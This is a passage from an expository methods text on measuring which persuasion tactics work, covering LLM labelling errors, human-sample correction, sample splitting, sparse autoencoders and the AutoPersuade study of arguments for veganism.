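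It is safer to show the model one argument at a time. When Labruna and colleagues asked four models which of two ChangeMyView replies was more persuasive, the models mostly chose the second reply. They picked the successful reply 78% to 85% of the time when it came second, but only 31% to 38% of the time when it came first.

The last step is to compare the model's labels with human ones. Ji and colleagues recruited 355 college-educated people, who had to pass a quiz on the four strategies before rating arguments. For the 587 debate arguments that at least three people rated, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human rating ranged from 0.60 for the emotional strategy to 0.72 for the moral one.

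Researchers also report how well labellers agree with one another, often using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each find a tactic in half of the arguments and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If each found the tactic in only 10% of the arguments, they would agree on 82% by chance. Even 90% agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

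The people in this study agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.15 on the five-point scale and 0.32 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. GPT-4o's five roles agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.80 for yes or no, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model played all five and would tend to repeat its mistakes. A better test is how closely a single labeller matches the average of the other people who rated the same argument. This correlation was 0.51 for the model and 0.33 for a briefly trained person, so the model is the better labeller for these strategies.

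The test was fairly easy, however, because models had written each argument to use or avoid a particular strategy. Ji and colleagues trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's labels and applied it to other texts. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 in US presidential debates, but in charity appeals its average causal score was only 0.05 higher for messages that people had labelled as logical appeals than for others. Researchers therefore need to check a labeller again before using it on a new kind of text.

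### Which tactics went with success

*Persuasion Index* relates its 15 dimensions to success in four collections of arguments, each with a different measure of success. In the first, crowdworkers chose the more convincing of two arguments from web debates. The second contains ChangeMyView replies, where success means earning a delta. In the third, from IBM, annotators judged the quality of arguments. The fourth, from Anthropic, records people's attitudes before and after they read an argument, and a rise of more than one point counts as success.

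The table gives results for six of the dimensions. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when an argument scores one standard deviation higher on that dimension and the same on the others. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Dimension | Web debates | ChangeMyView | IBM | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.49* | 0.15* | 0.14* | −0.03 |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
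| Emotional language | 0.26* | −0.03 | 0.22* | −0.03 |
| Authority | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Engagement | −0.14* | −0.02 | −0.27* | −0.06 |
| Propaganda | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.12* |

Of the 15 dimensions, evidence is the most consistently associated with success. In the web debates, arguments with one standard deviation more evidence had 1.63 times the odds of winning. But evidence had no significant association with success in the one collection that measured attitudes before and after reading. The only significant result there was that arguments with more propaganda features did worse. The full analysis has 58 such results, and about three would be significant by chance even if none of the dimensions mattered.

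The associations also vary by topic. In the web debates, language about future gains and losses was associated with success in arguments about whether a bad father is better than none (0.75), and with failure in arguments about who founded Singapore (−0.60). The negative results for engagement are hard to interpret because this dimension mostly counts features such as personal pronouns and questions, so a gripping story with few pronouns would get a low score.

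Ji and colleagues tested whether their four strategy scores help predict how people rate arguments. Adding the scores to a model that already used the text improved its predictions slightly in all five collections they tried. For example, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.68 in a collection of web debates, and from 0.26 to 0.34 in debates from an educational website. In one of the five collections, people rated how easy an argument was to interpret rather than how persuasive it was. The researchers added all four scores at once, so the improvement doesn't show which strategies went with higher ratings, or whether any went with lower ones.

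Labruna and colleagues applied the six propaganda techniques to pairs of ChangeMyView replies, only one of which had earned a delta. For each technique, a language model wrote an analysis of whether and how the reply used it, then gave a score from 1 to 10. A small neural network trained on these scores identified the successful reply in 61% to 65% of pairs, depending on the language model. When the same models were asked for a single persuasiveness score, with the original post as context, accuracy was 59% to 62%.

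The technique with the largest gap between successful and unsuccessful replies depended on which of the five models scored them. It was justification for Gemma 3 and Gemini 1.5, calls to act for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0, and manipulative wording for OpenAI's o3. But with every model, successful replies scored higher on average for all six techniques, including distraction and attacks on reputation.

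The instructions probably explain this odd result. In the second step, the model had to rate how persuasive the reply was, not how strongly it used the technique. Each reply therefore received six ratings of its persuasiveness, each following a different analysis. A high score for distraction may mean only that the model rated the reply as persuasive.

The researchers checked their scores against human labels of 536 news articles. For each technique, they used the cut-off between "no" and "yes" that worked best. For three of the four models, the best cut-off for manipulative wording was 0. The scale starts at 1, so this rule labelled every article as manipulative. It was right 91% of the time because nearly all the articles were, but its kappa would be zero. The study also used the scores to predict attitude change and donations to charity, but didn't report which techniques were associated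 with either. Its predictions of donations were less accurate than guessing the average amount every time.

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*. Three models rated ChangeMyView replies on eight features, and a classifier used the ratings to predict which of two replies had earned a delta. It was right 82% of the time with ratings from one of the models, Gemma 2. One of the best predictors was a feature called "influential" in the paper and "persuasive" in the prompt, which defined it as how effectively the comment influences the reader. Rating this feature means forecasting the outcome rather than identifying a tactic. The models also rated both replies in the same prompt, and Hoang and colleagues did not compare any of the ratings with human ones.

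### What wrong labels do to an estimate

Suppose that 100 arguments cite an expert and 100 don't, and that their average strengths are 0.20 and 0, so the true difference is 0.20. A model then mislabels a random 20% of each group.

| | Cite an expert | Don't cite one | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "expert" | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| Labelled "no expert" | 20 | 80 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

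The researcher sees a difference of 0.12 because wrong labels mix the two groups, as failed rewrites do. In general, random errors multiply the true difference by *p* + *q* − 1, where *p* and *q* are the shares of "expert" and "no expert" labels, respectively, that are right. Here the factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

Labelling errors shrink the measured difference more when a tactic is rare. If 100 arguments out of 1,000 cite an expert and the model again gets 20% of each group wrong, it will correctly label 80 of them but also give the "expert" label to 180 of the other 900. Only 31% of the "expert" labels are then right, and a true difference of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.06, so a researcher could easily conclude that the tactic doesn't work.

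Random labelling errors only shrink a real difference, but errors related to the outcome can create a difference where there is none. Suppose that citing an expert has no effect on an argument's strength. Of 200 arguments, 100 are strong (strength 1) and 100 are weak (strength 0), and half of each group cite an expert. An argument's strength influences the model's labels, so the model wrongly labels 10 strong arguments as citing an expert and misses the expert in 10 weak ones. The "expert" group now has 60 strong arguments and 40 weak ones, and the other group has 40 strong and 60 weak. Their average strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.20 that comes entirely from the labelling errors.

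Only 10% of the labels are wrong in this example, half the error rate of the first example. Researchers therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether labels are good enough. They also need to compare the errors in strong and weak arguments, and should avoid prompts that lead the model to rate an argument's quality.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

If errors are random, a researcher can estimate *p* and *q* by having people check some of the labels, then divide the observed difference by the factor. In the first example, 0.12/0.6 recovers the true difference of 0.20. This doesn't work when errors are related to the outcome, since dividing a false difference by 0.6 makes it larger.

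A more general method works for both kinds of error. People label a random sample of the arguments, and the researcher uses the mistakes they find to correct the totals for the whole pool. Each argument outside the sample keeps the model's label, 1 or 0. Each argument in the sample gets a corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being in the sample

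Suppose people check 40 of the 200 arguments in the last example, so each argument has a one-in-five chance of being checked. On average, they will find two of the 10 strong arguments that the model mislabelled. Each gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4, which is 5 lower than before, so each mistake they find counts as five. The number of strong arguments that cite an expert falls from 60 to 60 − 2 × 5 = 50. In the same way, the number of weak ones rises from 40 to 50, and the false difference disappears.

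These are averages, and a real sample might contain none of the mistakes or five of them. With 40 checks, this chance variation gives the corrected difference a standard error of about 0.09. Using only the 40 human labels would give a standard error of about 0.14, so the model's labels still add information. With 400 checks in a pool of 2,000, the standard error of the corrected difference would fall to about 0.03. Several statistical methods use this principle, including *design-based supervised learning* and *prediction-powered inference*.

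The correction assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful when people agree as poorly as they did in the study by Ji and colleagues. Having several people label each argument in the sample helps. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. If people still disagree, the definition of the tactic probably needs to be clearer.

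Even with perfect labels, a feature that predicts success may not cause it. In *Persuasion Index*, the "style" dimension, which covers length, rare words and punctuation, was one of the most useful for predicting winners in the web debates. But removing length alone reduced prediction accuracy almost as much as removing the whole dimension, so the apparent advantage of style was mostly an association with length.

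## Finding tactics that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list of tactics limits what a study can find, so researchers sometimes use an algorithm to search the texts for recurring features and see which ones correlate with persuasion. But an algorithm can propose thousands of features, and some will correlate with the outcome by chance.

### Testing on arguments that the search has not used

Suppose the strengths of 300 arguments have a standard deviation of 0.3, and an algorithm proposes 1,000 features, each present in half of the arguments. Even if none of the features affects strength, about 50 will show a difference in average strength, between arguments with and without the feature, that is significant at the 5% level. If the features are unrelated to one another, the largest difference will be about 0.12.

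*Sample splitting* guards against this by using one part of the data to find features and another to estimate their effects. In this invented example, a researcher randomly divides 600 arguments in half, searches the first half for features, and measures two promising ones again in the second. The true effect of naming a benefit is to add 0.10 to an argument's strength, and asking a question has no effect.

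| Feature | Difference in the first half | Difference in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Names a benefit | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Asks a question | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Asking a question did well in the first half by chance, as a few of 1,000 features will. In the second half, its result will usually fall within 0.07 of zero. The figure for naming a benefit also drops. The search selects features whose first-half effects look large, partly by chance, so their first-half figures tend to be too high even for tactics that work.

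Researchers still need to split their data when they assign arguments to readers at random. Random assignment makes the readers of different arguments comparable, but it does not stop a researcher from searching the results until something looks significant. Egami and colleagues point out that this is especially easy with texts, because researchers can redefine the features as they go, and people readily see meaning in chance patterns.

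A deeper problem is that the features themselves can depend on who happened to receive what. In an example from Egami and colleagues, a researcher sorts what four people say into topics. Each person would talk about one topic if they received the experimental treatment and a different one if they didn't.

| Person | With the treatment | Without the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
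| 3 and 4 | Polarisation | Immigration |

If chance assigns the treatment to persons 1 and 2, the researcher hears only about morals and immigration, and creates two categories. If it assigns the treatment to persons 1 and 3, the researcher hears about all four topics. Repeating the experiment could therefore change what the researcher measures, so it makes no sense to ask whether the estimates would be right on average. The same problem arises when an algorithm uses readers' responses to find features of arguments, because giving the arguments to different readers could produce different features. With sample splitting, the definitions come from the first half of the data, and nothing in the second half can change them.

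Egami and colleagues recommend an even split by default. The researcher should set the second half aside before doing anything else, even cleaning the text, and use it only once. Changing a definition after seeing the second-half results brings both problems back. A survey company can hold the second half until the definitions are final, to make the separation credible. If the pool contains several rewordings of one argument, they should all go in the same half, or the test will partly repeat the search.

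Splitting leaves fewer arguments for each step, and halving the number makes the standard errors about 41% larger. The researcher also has to decide how many arguments to keep for the test before knowing which features it will cover. A different split might lead to different features. Egami and colleagues regard this as a normal part of research, since two teams can notice different things in the same texts and both be right.

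### Features that explain both the words and the responses

Fong and Grimmer developed the *supervised Indian Buffet Process* to find features of texts that affect readers. It is named after a buffet because a text can have any number of features, just as a diner can take any number of dishes. But in an ordinary topic model, a text's topics are shares that add up to 100%, so more of one topic means less of another. If readers prefer texts with more about cost and less about health, researchers cannot tell from such a model which of the two changes readers liked.

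The supervised Indian Buffet Process has three parts:

1. **Features.** Each text *i* either has feature *k* (*z*ᵢₖ = 1) or lacks it (*z*ᵢₖ = 0).
2. **Words.** Each feature has a pattern of words that it makes more or less common. A text's expected wording is the sum of the patterns for the features it has.
3. **Responses.** Each feature adds an amount βₖ to the expected response, which is therefore the sum of *z*ᵢₖβₖ over all features.

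For example, if citing an expert adds 4 points to readers' ratings and naming a benefit adds 6, the model predicts that an argument with both will score 10 points higher than one with neither. The software estimates all three parts together, so the features have to account for readers' responses as well as the wording. A search based on wording alone could return many features that don't affect readers' responses.

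The researcher fits several versions of the model to the first half of the data and chooses the one with the clearest features. In the second half, the software uses only the words of each argument to assign features. If it also used the responses, it could create a false difference, just as labels influenced by an argument's quality do. A regression then estimates the effect of each feature.

Fong and Grimmer tested the method on 1,246 biographies of candidates for the US Congress, taken from Wikipedia and stripped of names. They asked 1,886 people to rate up to four candidates each from 0 to 100, and used half of the 5,303 ratings to search for features and the other half to test them. Readers gave lower ratings to lawyers and career politicians, and higher ratings to candidates with military service or advanced degrees. These estimates assume that the model's ten features capture everything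 in a biography that readers respond to.

A decade later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Algorithms Efficiently Identify Interpretable and Persuasive Message Features?*, applied the method to health messages. They combined the algorithm with sample splitting and refined the features with help from AI. One experiment used 377 anti-smoking messages and 1,206 Chinese men who smoked. The other used 1,759 messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines and 819 US adults. Messages that emphasised harm to health scored higher on persuasiveness and on argument strength (how strong an argument seems to readers). Political cues made social media messages about vaccines less persuasive.

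The result about political cues better shows the value of searching without a list, because standard lists of tactics concentrate on what to add to a message rather than what to leave out. Harm to health is an obvious point to raise with smokers and is partly a theme rather than a tactic, so that finding may not apply to other subjects. The vaccine experiment had more than twice as many messages as participants, so it was better suited to measuring features that many messages shared than to finding the best message.

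### Features from sparse autoencoders

An embedding captures much of a text's meaning, but people usually can't interpret its individual numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that converts the embedding into a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Training adjusts the network to bring the rebuilt embedding as close to the original as possible. Because the network can use only a few features per text, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a question to the reader.

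Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method for finding what predicts an outcome. For an embedding *e*, the network calculates the features *z* and the rebuilt embedding *ê*:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*(*e* − *b*) + *c*)) and *ê* = *Vz* + *b*

*W* and *V* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between *e* and *ê*. This step does not use the outcome.

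The researchers next selected features that predict the outcome, using a regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained. For each one, they gave GPT-4o ten texts in which the feature was highly active and ten in which it was barely active, and asked for a description of the difference. They generated three descriptions per feature and kept the one that best identified the highly active texts. Another model then checked whether each description applied to new texts, and the researchers used a regression to test whether the descriptions predicted the outcome in those texts.

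One of their datasets came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each of these experiments. They used about 8,800 pairs for the search and 4,400 for the test, and no headline appeared in both. Fifteen of the 20 descriptions were significant in the test, after a correction for the number of descriptions. The table shows six of them and, for each, how much the share of winning headlines differs between headlines that fit the description and those that don't.

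| Description | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mentions photography or images | +26 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +16 |
| Mentions something embarrassing or uncomfortable | +16 |
| Asks the reader a question | −12 |
| Mentions environmental issues | −15 |
| Mentions actions that benefit a community | −16 |

The researchers compared the best headline in each experiment with the worst, so these differences are larger than they would be for ordinary pairs. Clicks also measure curiosity more than persuasion, since a headline about an embarrassing incident may attract readers without changing anyone's mind.

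Movva and colleagues also predicted restaurant review ratings and the party of speakers in Congress. Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions held up in the test, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. But a description can hold up without being informative. In Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that the speaker was a Republican. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who managed the proceedings rather than how Republicans argue.

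### Applying autoencoders to paired choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to seven datasets of judgements about pairs of replies, with most replies written by chatbots. They gave the autoencoder the difference between the two replies' embeddings, which it represented with 32 features, about four of them active for any one pair. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Researchers could use the same procedure on pairs of arguments.

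| Source of the judgements | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where visitors vote on chatbots' replies | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Reddit votes | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |
| Reddit votes | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM, with many conversations about contentious subjects | States definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
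| Community Alignment, with replies meant to express diverse values | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

Preferences depended heavily on the setting. Jokes and an informal tone helped on Reddit, for example, but people disliked informality in PRISM. The researchers describe these results as correlations. After reading the replies, they concluded that people disliked mentions of sustainability because the subject was irrelevant to the questions. The figure for sustainability could easily be misread as a sign that the participants cared little about the environment, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

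The autoencoder also showed that datasets differed in what they could measure. Replies in PRISM varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, whereas those in Community Alignment varied more in content and values. This part of the analysis needs only the texts, so a researcher could run it on a pool of arguments before paying anyone to judge them, and check whether, say, nearly all of them have the same tone.

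Most argument pools are too small to train an autoencoder well. Even with the thousands of headlines from Upworthy, a larger network did not improve the predictions, perhaps because there were still too few. One solution is to train the network on other texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an existing network with about 65,000 features, whose input is the internal activity of a language model as the model processes a text.

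*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also takes its features from an autoencoder trained on outside texts. These features do not depend on the study's results, so a researcher can test all of them on the full data, with a stricter threshold. With 4,096 features, an effect would have to be about 4.4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, compared with 3.0 for 20 features found by splitting the data. But standard errors are smaller on the full data, so the smallest effect that would count as significant is almost the same size in both cases.

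### Asking a language model for explanations

A more direct approach is to show a language model some strong and weak arguments and ask what distinguishes them. Suppose it answers that the strong arguments name a concrete benefit. The researcher then has a second model label which new arguments do this, and tests whether those arguments are also stronger. One such method, HypoGeniC, repeatedly scores each explanation by how well it predicts the outcome, then asks the model for new explanations of the cases that the existing ones got wrong.

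In *Words that Work* (2024), Batista and Ross used a language model in this way on the Upworthy headlines to find ideas for marketing research. They arrived at five hypotheses and validated each with human labels. When Movva and colleagues tested these hypotheses on their own held-out headlines, the predictions had an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the chance that the predictions rank a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing would give 0.50. Adding the 15 significant descriptions from the autoencoder raised the AUC to 0.70. The autoencoder had an advantage because it supplied three times as many features, but all 15 remained significant alongside the original five.

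In their other comparisons, Movva and colleagues had each method produce 20 hypotheses per dataset. On the headlines, only three of HypoGeniC's hypotheses were significant, because many overlapped. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the autoencoder, but partly with hypotheses that roughly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". A model given persuasive arguments could just as easily produce the hypothesis that the strong ones are compelling.

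*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies the approach to paired choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain individual choices, and the method groups similar principles and tests them. Movva and colleagues compared the method's ten leading principles with their own ten leading features on each of five datasets. Of the 50 principles, 28 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 43 of the 50 features. The principles did better on one dataset, about safety, when both sets were in the same regression.

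Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model finds known patterns by hiding texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder method found the combinations. A language model given the whole collection found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts. In a separate comparison of datasets, using only language models cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder method.

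Developers of autoencoder methods ran all of these comparisons, mostly with language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Argument pools are also small enough for a model to read easily at once, since 300 arguments of 20 words come to 6,000 words. But the experiment with hidden texts suggests that a model can miss things even in text it can read in full, so a researcher should repeat the request with the arguments in different orders. Testing the model's proposals on new arguments can eliminate false explanations, but it won't reveal explanations the model missed.

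### Names that do not fit their features

An algorithm can find a pattern, but a person or a language model has to name it, and a wrong name leads to a false claim about a tactic even when the pattern is real. Fong and Grimmer named their features from lists of typical words. One list included "fraternity", "phi" and "delta" alongside "air force", "war ii" and "reserve". Naming that feature "military service" would ignore the fraternities, although any effect could come from either.

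Language models also produce names of uneven quality. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o generate ten names for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews and scored each name by F1, which is 1 when a name picks out exactly the right texts. For a typical feature, the best name scored 0.79 and the worst 0.53. For one feature, the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings in new reviews, while another name, roughly "mentions an attempt by the restaurant to respond to a complaint", explained almost none.

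The researchers also proved how much a poor name can matter. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without the feature. The difference between texts that do and don't fit the name is then at least *S* − δ, where:

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the named concept)

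Precision is how often the feature is present when the name fits, and recall is how often the name fits when the feature is present. Suppose the feature and the named concept each appear in 10% of texts, and the feature raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If precision and recall are both 95%, δ is 0.05/0.9 = 0.056, so the success rate is at least 14 points higher for texts that fit the name than for texts that don't. If they are both 79%, δ is 0.23, and the formula no longer guarantees that texts that fit the name do better.

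The best reply to this objection is to test the name instead of the feature. Movva and colleagues did this with the headlines by having a model label the new ones using only the descriptions. The changes in win rate from *What's in My Human Feedback?* were measured for the features, which the names describe only loosely. The average correlation between names and features was 0.33, although the researchers discarded names whose correlation was not statistically significant. Anyone who wants to act on such a result should first read some of the texts behind it.

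### Features that change between runs

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so two runs on the same texts can produce different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Another 2025 paper, cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), found that autoencoders do not produce a single correct set of units for analysis.

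The researcher's settings also affect the features. A small network might have one feature for any mention of price, while a larger one has separate features for high and low prices. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct features with a network of size 32 and 72 with a network of size 128. The number of tactics found in an argument pool therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher chooses to divide them.

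To address the worry about random starts, Movva and colleagues trained two networks on the same data. Most features in one run had a close counterpart in the other. For example, one run had "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" and the other had "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". A different embedding model also gave similar features. But they matched features by how similar their names were, and their networks had only 32 features, so larger networks may be less stable.

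If naming a benefit raises persuasion in a proper test, that result holds even if another run would not have found that feature. But since runs can find different features, a researcher cannot present the features from one run as a complete list, or conclude that a tactic missing from it has no effect.

### Weak results on other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders help to detect known properties of text, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness. They used 113 such tasks and five standard methods. Adding a method based on autoencoders slightly lowered average performance on new texts, even though that method looked best for 14 tasks during development. It also did not help when data were scarce or contained errors.

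Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these results concern a different use of autoencoders. An autoencoder can list possibilities that nobody has specified, but it is a poor way to detect something a researcher can already specify, because it loses some of the information in its input. Several of these researchers also developed the method for headlines, so they have an interest in defending this distinction, but it fits most of the evidence.

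Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for misleading correlations and faulty data, which is closer to discovery. Simple methods did about as well as autoencoders there, which fits less well with the account above. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, autoencoders did better. A language model could give statistically reliable names to an average of 19.6 of 32 autoencoder features, compared with 12.7 when the researchers used the most variable numbers in the embeddings and 4.9 when they used principal components, a standard method of summarising data. Autoencoders therefore seem to make features easier to name, though a simpler method may find some of the same ones.

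The autoencoder loses some information, so it can still miss a tactic. On the headlines, predictions from its full set of features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings, so the features were missing something that affected clicks. Once a search has found and named a tactic, the researcher can measure it without the autoencoder, by labelling new arguments with a language model and correcting the labels against a human sample, as for any tactic listed in advance.

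## A full run from arguments to tests: the AutoPersuade study

Saenger and colleagues used the whole procedure to study which arguments for veganism people find persuasive. They wrote a pool of arguments, had people compare them, looked for recurring themes, estimated the themes' effects and tested the results on new arguments. In the tests, changing a theme made ordinary arguments more or less persuasive, in line with the estimates, but the researchers could not reliably improve the best arguments.

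### Writing 1,309 arguments

The researchers collected 93 arguments, mostly from longer animal rights essays on advocacy websites. GPT-4 summarised each argument three times in about 160 characters. It then expanded each of the first two summaries into five "more persuasive" versions of about 280 characters, and the third into three "less persuasive" versions of the same length. This gave 13 versions of each argument, or 1,209 in total. GPT-4 also produced ten arguments without a human source and expanded them into another 100 versions.

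The texts were similar in length, and because one model wrote them all, they differed little in fluency. The "less persuasive" versions served as a check, since a survey that measured persuasiveness should rank them lower. It ranked them only slightly lower, with an average Bradley–Terry score of 0.96, compared with 1.03 for the "more persuasive" versions. If these scores are abilities on the Bradley–Terry model's ratio scale, a typical "more persuasive" version would beat a typical "less persuasive" one about 52% of the time.

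The pool's 1,309 texts come from 103 original arguments. Texts that come from the same argument share most of their content, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests.

### Eight comparisons per argument

The survey ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Small pilot studies there had produced answers of mixed quality, so the researchers admitted only English-speaking adults in the US with "Master" status, which workers earn through a consistently good record. In each session, a participant saw five random pairs of arguments, with the two in each pair side by side, and chose the more persuasive one from each pair. The researchers rejected two of 1,038 sessions because the participants thought the arguments were about political participation. The remaining 1,036 sessions produced 5,180 comparisons. The argument on the right won 49.9% of them, so position made no visible difference.

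Each comparison involves two arguments, so each argument appeared about eight times, compared with 79 times in the British study by Blumenau and Lauderdale. With eight comparisons, the standard error of an argument's strength is about 2/√8 = 0.71. In the British study, the strengths of arguments on the same side had a standard deviation of 0.47. If the arguments for veganism vary as much, only about 0.47²/(0.47² + 0.71²) = 31% of the variation in their measured strengths reflects real differences between them, and the rest is due to chance.

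This is less of a problem for estimating the effect of a theme, which many arguments share, than for finding the best arguments. If all 1,309 arguments were equally persuasive and each appeared in exactly eight comparisons, each would have a 9/256 chance of winning at least seven, so about 46 would do so by luck.

### How the SUN topic model works

The researchers developed the *SUN topic model* ("supervised semi-non-negative") to find themes that affect persuasiveness. Like the supervised Indian Buffet Process, it finds features that explain both the texts and the responses to them. But it works from embeddings instead of word counts and measures how strongly each feature is present, not just whether it is present.

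The model consists of two approximations, which share the same table of features:

M ≈ WB and Y ≈ Wγ

| Symbol | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1,536 numbers per argument | The arguments' embeddings |
| Y | One number per argument | The arguments' measured strengths |
| W | Ten numbers per argument | The *loadings*, or how strongly each theme is present |
| B | 1,536 numbers per theme | The pattern that each theme adds to an embedding |
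| γ | One number per theme | The amount that each theme adds to an argument's strength |

The researcher supplies M and Y, and the software calculates the other three. An invented example with two themes and two-number embeddings shows how all five are related.

| Theme | Pattern (B) | Added strength (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.3 |
| Ethics | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Suppose an argument has a loading of 2 on health and 1 on ethics. The model predicts that its embedding is 2 × (0.4, −0.2) + 1 × (−0.1, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.1) and that its strength is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.4. If the real embedding is (0.8, 0.1) and the measured strength is 0.2, the squared errors are 0.01 for the embedding and 0.04 for the strength.

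The software looks for the loadings, patterns and added strengths that minimise a weighted sum of these errors over all the arguments:

*L* = α × ½‖M − WB‖² + (1 − α) × ½‖Y − Wγ‖²

The double bars with a square mean the sum of the squared entries. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α of the Bradley–Terry model. When α is close to 1, the model finds themes that describe what the arguments are about, whether or not readers respond to them. When α is close to 0, it finds whatever best accounts for the strengths, which may be hard to recognise as a theme and may partly reflect luck. Setting α to 0.5 need not give embeddings and strengths equal influence, because each argument has 1,536 embedding errors and only one strength error. The researchers standardised both and then halved the embeddings so that neither would dominate just because its numbers varied more.

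The loadings cannot be negative. An argument can be mostly, slightly or not at all about health, but a negative amount of health would be hard to interpret. The researchers found that this restriction made the themes easier to name. B and γ can be negative, because embeddings contain negative numbers and a theme can make an argument weaker. This is why the term is "semi-non-negative". As in the supervised Indian Buffet Process, an argument can have more of one theme without having less of another.

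A standard algorithm can minimise *L* once the two approximations are combined into one. Multiplying the embeddings by √α and the strengths by √(1 − α) makes this possible, because each argument's strength can then be treated as one more number in its embedding. The algorithm first sorts the arguments into ten clusters, which provide rough loadings. It then calculates the best patterns and added strengths for the current loadings, improves the loadings for those patterns, and repeats both steps. The researchers ran 100 rounds.

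### Choosing ten themes

The researchers chose α and the number of themes by *cross-validation*. They divided the training arguments into ten parts, fitted the model to nine of them and predicted the strengths in the tenth, repeating this until each part had been predicted once. Ten themes and α = 0.5 predicted well compared with other settings. With these settings, the SUN model also did well against three standard prediction methods (lasso, gradient boosting and random forests) that used the same embeddings. Those methods do not have to produce features that a person can name, so the SUN model gained interpretability while losing little accuracy.

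Even with these settings fixed, the algorithm can reach different solutions from different random starting points. The researchers therefore fitted several models and compared their predictions on a fifth of the training data. They also read arguments with high, middling and low loadings on each theme, and chose a model whose themes seemed coherent and distinct. Another researcher might have chosen a different one. When they repeated the analysis with another embedding model, they found ten themes that roughly matched the first ten, but loadings on matching themes correlated at only 0.4 to 0.8. At the lower end of this range, which arguments count as containing a theme depends considerably on the embedding model.

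### Which themes helped

The researchers had used sample splitting, setting aside about a third of the pool for estimating effects. For each of these arguments, they kept the patterns in B fixed and calculated the loadings from the embedding, without using the argument's strength. They then used a regression to relate strength to the ten loadings and length.

The table gives the estimates from a regression on 505 held-out arguments. The researchers standardised the strengths and recommend doing the same with the loadings, so each estimate is roughly the change in strength, in standard deviations, when a theme's loading is one standard deviation higher. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

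| Theme | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient use of resources | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Health benefits | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Individual contributions and responsibility | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Climate change and sustainability | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Exploitation, suffering and compassion | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Uncertainty and generalisations | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
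| Treatment of cows and chickens | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| Addressing criticism and fallacies | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.04 |
| Morals, ethics and justifications | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
| Animal rights and speciesism | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.12 |

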